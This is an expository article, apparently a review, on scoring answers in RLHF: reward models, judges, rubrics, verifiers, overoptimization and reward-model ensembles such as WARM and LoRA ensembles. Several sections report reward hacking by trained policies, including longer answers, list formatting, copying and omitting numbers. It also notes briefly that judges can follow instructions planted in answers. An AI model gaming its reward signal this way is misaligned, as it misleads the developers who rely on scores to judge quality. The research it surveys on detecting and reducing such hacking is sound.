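# Combining reward models, judges and verifiers in reinforcement learning from human feedback: cost and reliability

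## How answers are scored during training, and why one scorer is rarely enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot read every answer produced during training, so in the classic version developers collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Many pipelines now add to or replace the reward model with language models acting as judges, checklists written for each prompt, and programs that test whether an answer is correct.

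The update gets all its information about quality from the scorer. If the scorer rates long answers above good ones, training produces long answers.

### One training step

The model in training is the policy, and each answer sampled from it is a rollout. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its settings in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which makes it a convenient example. Every step took 32 questions and sampled 16 rollouts for each, 512 in all. The 16 rollouts for one question form a group. A scorer gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, and the training code turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with its own group, whose rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

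$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_R}$$

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct and score 1 while the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the scorer mistakenly passes one wrong answer, that answer's advantage rises to +1.48 and the advantage of each correct answer falls to +1.48, so training reinforces the wrong answer and gives the correct ones less credit.

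The update then raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Its simplest form minimizes the average of $-A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y_i$ for prompt $x_i$. DeepSeek's version also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, which limits how much one update can change the policy.

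DeepSeek researchers introduced this scheme, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and that network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO saves memory by using the group average instead. However, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group, so GRPO usually runs with far more rollouts per prompt, each of which must be scored.

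Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions with nearly uniform results. If only 1 rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, more than twice that of a correct rollout when 4 in 16 are correct. If all 16 rollouts score the same, the numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Some teams leave the division out.

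The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before training. The full objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently two models distribute probability over answers, and is zero when the distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the scorer saw in its own training, where its scores should be most trustworthy. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty restrained drift since the last replacement but put no firm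 limit on total drift.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its text output replaced by a layer that returns one number. Its training data are triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

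Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator picks either answer. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other answer, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. The gradient is therefore largest for pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

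Only the difference between two scores enters this loss. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This means a score of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 1 on another. The constant doesn't affect advantages within a group, because subtracting the group mean removes it. A scorer that only compares answers in pairs can also supply advantages directly, because a rollout's lead over the average of the others equals the average of its pairwise leads.

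The labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another on 60 to 75% of pairs. Many developers now take preferences from another language model, which is cheaper. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek then averaged the verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear gap between the two answers, and matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset. That left 66,000 pairs.

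### The scorers

Four types of scorer recur in current pipelines.

| Scorer | Takes in | Returns | Can assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and one answer; some versions take two answers | One number, without writing text | Any answer that resembles its preference data |
| Judge | Prompt, one or more answers, instructions for judging | A written grade or verdict, often after reasoning | Any answer, including ones whose correctness takes working out |
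| Rubric | Prompt, one answer, a list of criteria for that prompt | One verdict per criterion, then a weighted average | Whatever its writer can list in advance |
| Verifier | One answer, plus a reference answer, a test suite or a rule | Pass or fail, or the share of checks passed | Final answers in mathematics, running code, length, format, required words |

Terms vary in the literature. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses "discriminative reward model" for a network that returns a number and "generative reward model" for a judge. It also distinguishes models that score a finished answer from models that score each reasoning step. Step-by-step scores carry more information, but they take more compute, and good training data for them are expensive.

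Reward models tend to fail by rewarding surface features. Xu and colleagues cite results from the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer notices small errors of content despite attractive style. A strong reward model of the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the better answer 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. DeepSeek-R1 used as a judge reached 78.9%. Reward models have since caught up on this test. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the successor Skywork model at 86.5%, slightly above the 85.1% of the much larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B used as a judge.

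Although the reward model did well on the benchmark, training with it improved some skills and not others. Weng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each scorer, using the same prompts and budget. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the policy started at 57.1 and ended at 56.1 with the Skywork reward model and 64.6 with a single overall score from the Qwen judge. On WritingBench, it started at 50.4 and ended at 58.7 with the reward model but only 53.2 with the judge. A team that chose a scorer based on only one of these tests would have chosen the worse one for the other.

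Judges have their own weaknesses. Their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers, so DeepSeek shuffled it. They can also follow instructions planted in an answer, and they are unreliable at checking whether an answer meets precise requirements. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how often a scorer ranks the better answer first, the Qwen judge that Weng and colleagues tested scored 61.8 on precise instruction following, compared with 90.5 on safety and 84.4 on mathematics.

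A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. In Weng and colleagues' system, a language model writes weighted criteria for each prompt before training starts, and a judge marks each criterion yes, partly or no (1, 0.5 or 0). Scoring criteria separately can miss how the parts of an answer fit together, and poorly chosen criteria mislead the judge. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a Qwen3.6 judge scored 77.2 on RewardBench 2 without a rubric, 75.8 with a rubric it had written itself and 74.8 with one written by another model.

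Ranking accuracy seems to be a rather loose guide to how well a scorer will work in training. In one system, Weng and colleagues found that the rubric alone ranked answers less accurately than the overall score (77.0 against 80.0 on RewardBench 2) but produced a model that wrote better (57.9 against 53.2 on WritingBench). Rubrics also did better in *ARES* (2026), which compared three rewards on the same training data. The average benchmark result after training was 52.7 with rubrics written for each question, 51.8 with one general rubric and 49.5 with a single overall judgment.

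Verifiers are the hardest scorers to fool on the questions they can check, but they can check few questions. DeepSeek assembled about 80,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science and logic whose answers a rule could check. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. Another 66,000 general prompts, such as creative writing and role-play, had no such check. A verifier can also pass a flawed answer. Matching against a reference answer rewards a correct number reached through faulty reasoning, and a test suite catches only the bugs that its cases exercise.

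### Overoptimization

A scorer that is usually right can still ruin a policy, because training steers the policy toward cases where the scorer is wrong. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. Overoptimization means continuing to train after improvements in the score stop reflecting better answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a gold judge, a stronger scorer that stands in for true quality. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized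 a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

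$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient above. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point, which is $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

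Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as reflecting two kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy wastes part of the optimization from the start, which lowers $\alpha$. The $\beta$ term mostly reflects errors on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy eventually writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be optimized further against them. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

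The KL penalty gave little protection in this setup. It made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the starting policy the gold score was the same with or without it, so its effect was like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models and wrong labels on 25% of the pairs. There, a penalty alone could stop the decline, but only at a strength that reduced performance considerably, and they combined several reward models instead.

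Later work asked how much extra preference data buys. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The bare formula implies that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 11%. It also implies that the permitted drift should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Their experiments varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, and the best gold score followed the predicted curve closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the match to a full training run is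 still an extrapolation. If it holds, collecting more labels is a slow way out of overoptimization.

A gold judge is also an easier target than people. The experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold judge, but not the further gap between what annotators choose and what they want. But the effect also appears in production-scale training. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

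### What each scorer costs to call

The 512 rollouts of one DeepSeek-sized step are a common basis for comparing scoring methods. One reward model needs one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network, per rollout. A rubric of ten criteria plus one overall score, as Weng and colleagues use, needs eleven judge calls per rollout. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts takes $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ comparisons.

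| Scoring method | Calls per group of 16 | Calls per step of 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 16 | 512 forward passes |
| Five reward models | 80 | 2,560 forward passes |
| Judge comparing every pair | 120 | 3,840 judge calls |
| Ten-item rubric plus overall score | 176 | 5,632 judge calls |

Showing each pair in both orders to cancel the effect of position would double the pairwise figure to 7,680. The rubric would need about 59 million calls over a run of 10,400 steps, the length DeepSeek reports for its R1-Zero model.

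A language model can read a whole text in one forward pass, processing all its tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel. It writes one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass that cannot begin until the previous one has finished. A reward model only reads the answer and returns a number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why scoring with a reward model is considerably cheaper than generating the answers. A judge reads the answer in the same way, but then needs further passes to write its response.

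How much more computation a judge needs than a reward model depends mainly on how much the judge writes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects several comparisons. In one, a reasoning judge produced about 900 to 1,100 tokens per verdict, while a reward model produced the equivalent of one. In another, the reward model took under 0.1 seconds per task and the judge more than 10. In a third, the judge took only about five times as long, at 92.5 seconds for a thousand samples against 18.7 for the reward model. *Think Twice* (2025) timed a 7-billion-parameter reward model at 0.015 seconds on two high-end graphics processors. At 900 tokens per verdict, a judge comparing all 3,840 pairs would write about 3.5 million tokens in every training step just to score the answers. A rubric requires more calls, but a call that returns only "yes", "partly"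 or "no" can be short, so you can't tell which method is slower from the number of calls alone.

This comparison doesn't include exact checks, which need no graphics memory. Compiling and running programs does take time, so DeepSeek hid the delay by running its checks while other stages of the step were still in progress.

Speed, accuracy, coverage and resistance to exploitation therefore trade off against one another, and DeepSeek's final training stage shows one compromise. DeepSeek used rules to score mathematics, code and logic, because it had seen reward hacking of learned reward models in large runs. It used reward models for general prompts, where no rule applied, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on their scores risked the same hacking. This limited the damage but also cut short the policy's training on writing, advice and conversation.

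## Ensembles of learned reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores into one number. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model will often score poorly with the others, so the combined score should be harder to exploit, and training should be able to run longer before quality falls. Longer training would be useful to a team like DeepSeek, which kept its reward-model stage short to avoid hacking. However, each added model requires another forward pass per rollout.

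### Where the members' differences come from

An ensemble only helps if its members make different errors, so developers vary something between the training runs. Varying the random seed for fine-tuning takes the least compute. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model with the same settings, and the seed changed only the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. They trained each copy on all the comparisons because reward models trained on fewer performed worse.

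In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) also varied the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random), and started the runs from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each run used a different seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A team without the budget for repeated pretraining can use base models from different developers instead. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, built ensembles from five models from three families.

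Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can still behave differently in use. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 models at their largest size to judge summaries, and these averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, because it moved the policy's answers away from the data on which the models agreed.

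### Three rules for combining the scores

Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The minimum uses only the lowest score from any member. The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$, so answers on which the members disagree lose reward. All three rules return one number per rollout, so the advantage formula works as it does with a single reward model.

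The table applies the rules to three invented answers to one prompt, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.000 | 1.9 | 1.998 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 3.8, 0.2, 3.0 | 2.900 | 0.2 | 1.932 |
| C | 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.100 | 4.0 | 4.098 |

The mean favors B over A because B's four high scores outweigh the 0.2 from the fourth model. The minimum favors A by a wide margin. The variance penalty also favors A, but only narrowly, and it would favor B if $\lambda$ were below about 0.47. These two cautious rules prevent a mistake if the fourth model's low score reflects a real fault in B, but they reject the better answer if that score is wrong.

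Suppose C is a poor answer, with a true quality of 1, and all five models overrate it because they all reward a feature such as its length. C wins under every rule, and the variance of its scores is as small as A's. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal an error that all of them share, so detecting it requires information from outside the ensemble.

One inflated score also distorts the other advantages in its group and can make a good answer's advantage negative. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), the unreliable answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and a good answer gets −0.15.

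Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are cases of one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight toward the low-scoring members but pays for moving away from equal weights. With $t$ as the price, the resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -t \,\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i/t}\Big)$$

When the penalty on unequal weights, $t$, is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As $t$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. For values of $t$ in between, the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2t)$ is an approximation, which is exact if the uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed.

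The approximation fails when $t$ is small. For answer B at $t = 1$, the full formula gives 1.67 and the variance penalty gives 1.93, which is close enough. At $t = 0.1$, the full formula gives 0.36 but the penalty gives −6.78, which can't be a weighted average of the five scores because it is far below the lowest of them, 0.2.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $t$ equal to the KL coefficient, so that $\lambda$ needs no tuning. That looks risky with the small coefficients now in use. A KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply $\lambda = 50$, a hundred times the value that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n sampling. Hahami and colleagues do allow $t$ and the KL coefficient to differ by a constant factor. They also point out that a variance estimated from five scores has a typical relative error of about 71%.

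### Why the scores need a common scale

The example assumed that a score of 2.0 means the same thing from all five models. Preference training doesn't guarantee this, because a model's scores for one prompt can all shift by the same amount without changing its preferences. Suppose the first model scores every answer to this prompt five points lower. Answer A's scores become −3.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and B's become −1.0, 3.5, 3.8, 0.2 and 3.0.

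The mean still favors B by 0.9, because the shift lowers both means equally. But the minimum now favors B too, −1.0 against −3.0, because the first model always has the lowest score and the other four no longer affect the result. The variance penalty also switches to B, 0.03 against −1.00, so under both methods a meaningless constant has overridden the fourth model's preference against B.

Eisenstein and colleagues removed this freedom during training by adding a small term to the loss for each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

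$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

The term is smallest when the two scores sum to zero, so every member learns to put the midpoint of a typical pair near zero. The coefficient $\eta$ is small enough that the preference data largely determine the gap between the two scores.

Scores from different developers' models can also differ in spread. If one member's scores range over 20 points and another's over 2, the first dominates the mean. Afrin and Shihab therefore subtract an average from each member's scores and divide by a scale factor, both estimated on separate data. This applies the same correction to every prompt, so offsets specific to one prompt remain and inflate the apparent disagreement between members. A training pipeline that groups responses by prompt can remove these offsets by subtracting each member's group average before combining the scores.

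### Coste and colleagues: strong results with artificial labels

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models, using the gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold judge labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and they made a noisy version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels. They trained ensembles of five small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against these ensembles, using both best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and PPO for 3,000 steps.

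In best-of-n sampling, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy, as one would expect from answer B.

Overoptimization was harder to control under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality, as mentioned earlier. The ensemble's main benefit under PPO was therefore that a weak KL penalty was enough, which let the policy move further from its starting point.

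The members' disagreement during training suggests how this works. With noisy labels, variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. A penalty that small would not put A ahead of B in the example above, but PPO applies it over thousands of updates, and each update makes answers the members disagree on a little less likely.

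Increasing the ensemble from three members to four visibly improved performance, but adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles also outperformed single models when both used more preference data or 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so ensembling can be combined with both changes.

These are strong results, but the setup suited ensembles because randomly flipped labels contain no pattern for all five members to learn. Human annotators make systematic errors, such as favoring an answer because it is long, and every member trained on their choices can learn those errors.

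### Eisenstein and colleagues: pretraining seeds, and the hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. In the third, the policy summarized news articles, and the reward measured whether each summary was factually consistent with its article. They compared ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

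Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained with different seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. In a test on Reddit summaries, each ensemble selected the summary with the highest mean score from up to 64 samples, and a larger reward model compared it with an ordinary sample from the policy. With 3-billion-parameter members, the selected summary won 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single model. Varying only the fine-tuning seeds therefore achieved 2 of the 4.7 percentage points of improvement without any extra pretraining.

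Pretraining ensembles also had the advantage in reinforcement learning. With the same larger model as judge, overoptimization was most common for single reward models and still frequent for fine-tuning ensembles. It occurred for pretraining ensembles only when their members were of the smallest size.

However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general Google language model that had not been trained on that data, and they found more reward hacking. An evaluation can understate reward hacking when the gold judge is trained on the same data as the ensemble.

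The two studies also disagree about the minimum. Coste and colleagues found it among the best rules, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall, with the mean usually at or near the top. Hahami and colleagues offer the explanation that the minimum discards every score except the lowest, which is wasteful when an ensemble is small or its members are similar. Label noise probably matters too, since Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules helped most when the labels were noisy.

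Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific hacks and found five that even ensembles with different pretraining failed to prevent:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. The share rose to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied more. The longest sequence of characters shared with the original post doubled.
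- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

The same habits appeared in policies trained on the individual members, so averaging the members could not remove them. Annotators favored longer summaries only slightly, but training exaggerated this preference far beyond anything in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as they do for Answer C.

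*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, the quality of the trained policy approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of members. Quadrupling the number of members would then halve the bound on the remaining gap. If the members share a bias, training still converges, but to the policy that is best according to the biased average.

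### One trunk with several heads

The memory and computation needed for a full ensemble grow in proportion to the number of models. Five 7-billion-parameter reward models take about 70 GB for their weights alone, at two bytes per parameter. Most of that memory holds five nearly identical copies of one language model, so researchers have looked for ways to get the benefit of an ensemble without the copies.

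*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble of reward models that share everything except the last layer. The answer passes once through a single network, the trunk, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. Each of several heads then computes a score as a weighted sum of the features. Training updates the trunk and the heads together, and the reward is the lowest score.

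One study compared three heads on a shared reward model with three separate reward models. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold judge had 6.7 billion. Under PPO, the two methods reached similar gold scores, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model. The shared model also took less compute to train, because it needed one pass through the preference data while each separate model got three.

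Heads that share a trunk are less diverse than separate models. They all use the same features, so if the trunk doesn't represent a fault in an answer, no head can penalize it. The rule for combining scores also matters more than in a full ensemble. Each head computes a weighted sum of the features, and the mean of those sums is another weighted sum that a single head could compute. Only the minimum or a variance penalty uses the differences between heads. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to their errors. They suspect the summarization task in that work was the reason, but they tested their own method on only one dataset.

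### LoRA ensembles

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows more variety at a small cost in memory. It freezes the pretrained weight matrix $W$ of a layer and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; r \ll d$$

Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own $A$ and $B$ in the adapted layers, and all members share the frozen $W$. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained a five-member ensemble on Llama2-7B. The ensemble had roughly 90 million trainable parameters, equal to 1.25% of the model's parameters.

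Ensemble members trained with plain LoRA were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training and then barely distinguished good answers from those of an overoptimized policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a loss term that rewards diversity. They stack the members' $A$ matrices vertically and increase the nuclear norm of the stack, which grows as the rows point in more varied directions. If all members were identical, the stack would have no more independent rows than a single member.

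On a dataset of helpful conversations, accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for the plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a much smaller base model, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy. Zhai and colleagues did not include an ensemble of five fully fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using LoRA to save memory.

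In the summarization experiment, training on the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to clear overoptimization. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the mean eliminated it. Zhai and colleagues warn that this penalty can also discourage good but unusual answers.

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Each adapter changes the activations inside the network, so computing five separate scores still takes five passes through the shared weights. Computing the nuclear norm also slows training.

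### Averaging the weights into one model

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, removes the extra passes too. Ramé and colleagues proceed in three steps. They start several reward models from the same pretrained network, fine-tune each with slightly different settings, and then average the resulting parameters one by one:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one ordinary reward model, which scores an answer in one pass. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, and it fails with networks trained from scratch. It works here because fine-tuning moves the models only a short way from their common starting point, so averaging them also gives a good model. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pretraining, and ensembles of such models worked best for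 Eisenstein and colleagues.

Ramé and colleagues also explain why averaging parameters might do more than imitate an ensemble. In a simplified two-layer model, each training run learns a given feature with probability $p$. Averaging the members' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. With parameter averaging, a feature that 9 runs in 10 learn keeps 0.81 of its full weight, but one that only 1 run in 10 learns keeps 0.01. Parameter averaging therefore nearly removes the quirks of single runs, such as memorized wrong labels, but it does not reduce a preference for length that every run learns, because $p = 1$.

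In the main experiment on weight averaged reward models (WARM), which used Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on the best single reward model. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labeled the training data. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking longer than averaging six but didn't raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

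WARM also beat an ordinary ensemble, but because of cost, Ramé and colleagues tested only an ensemble of two. Coste and colleagues had found visible gains up to four members, so this result doesn't show that WARM would beat a larger ensemble. WARM also gives only one score per answer, so it's impossible to take the minimum or penalize variance, and disputed answers like B no longer stand out.

### Merging experts: UMM-RM

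Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create variety among copies of layers within one model and then merge the copies. They begin with a fine-tuned language model and make eight copies of its feed-forward layers, the blocks that process each token separately. One copy, the shared expert, is always active and contributes 75% of the layer's output. For each token, a small router network selects two, four or six of the other seven copies, and the selected copies supply the remaining 25%. Fu and Xue train the resulting model, a mixture of experts, on preference data.

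A weighted average of the eight copies' parameters then merges them into one model. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and a short calibration run on 1,000 preference pairs divides the remaining 0.25 among the other seven. The merged reward model has the same size and speed as the original.

In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the versions trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models under all three rules. They also beat a WARM model averaged from three reward models. Their gold scores still declined after peaking, but ended well above that of a single reward model.

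The advantage is less clear in the finished answers. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the answers, the six-expert version beat the mean of four reward models in 22.0% of cases and lost in 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% of its comparisons with the same ensemble and lost 17.1%.

There are other reasons for caution. The single reward model in these tests was so weak that beating it means little. On one dataset, it picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The gold judge was trained on the same preference data as the models under test, a setup that hid some of the reward hacking in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The method is also sensitive to the shared expert's weight. The policy hacked the reward when the weight was 0.1, and the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tried when it was 0.9.

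### What the substitutes save

The table compares the methods for a 7-billion-parameter reward model with five ensemble members, or eight experts for UMM-RM. The memory figures are based on two bytes per parameter and include only the weights needed for scoring.

| Method | Memory for weights | Forward passes per answer | Training needed | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 14 GB | 1 | One fine-tuning run | No |
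| Full ensemble | 70 GB | 5 | Five runs | Yes |
| Shared trunk, five heads | About 14 GB | 1 | One run | Yes, from the same features |
| LoRA ensemble | About 14.2 GB | 5, through shared weights | One run that trains five sets of adapters | Yes |
| WARM | 14 GB | 1 | Five runs | No |
| UMM-RM | 14 GB | 1 | One run of a larger network, then calibration | No |

The shared trunk keeps a warning signal with the least compute, and WARM filters out noise that differs between runs with the least compute. Neither addresses the five hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found, since those persisted in an ensemble that was more diverse and used more compute than any of the substitutes.

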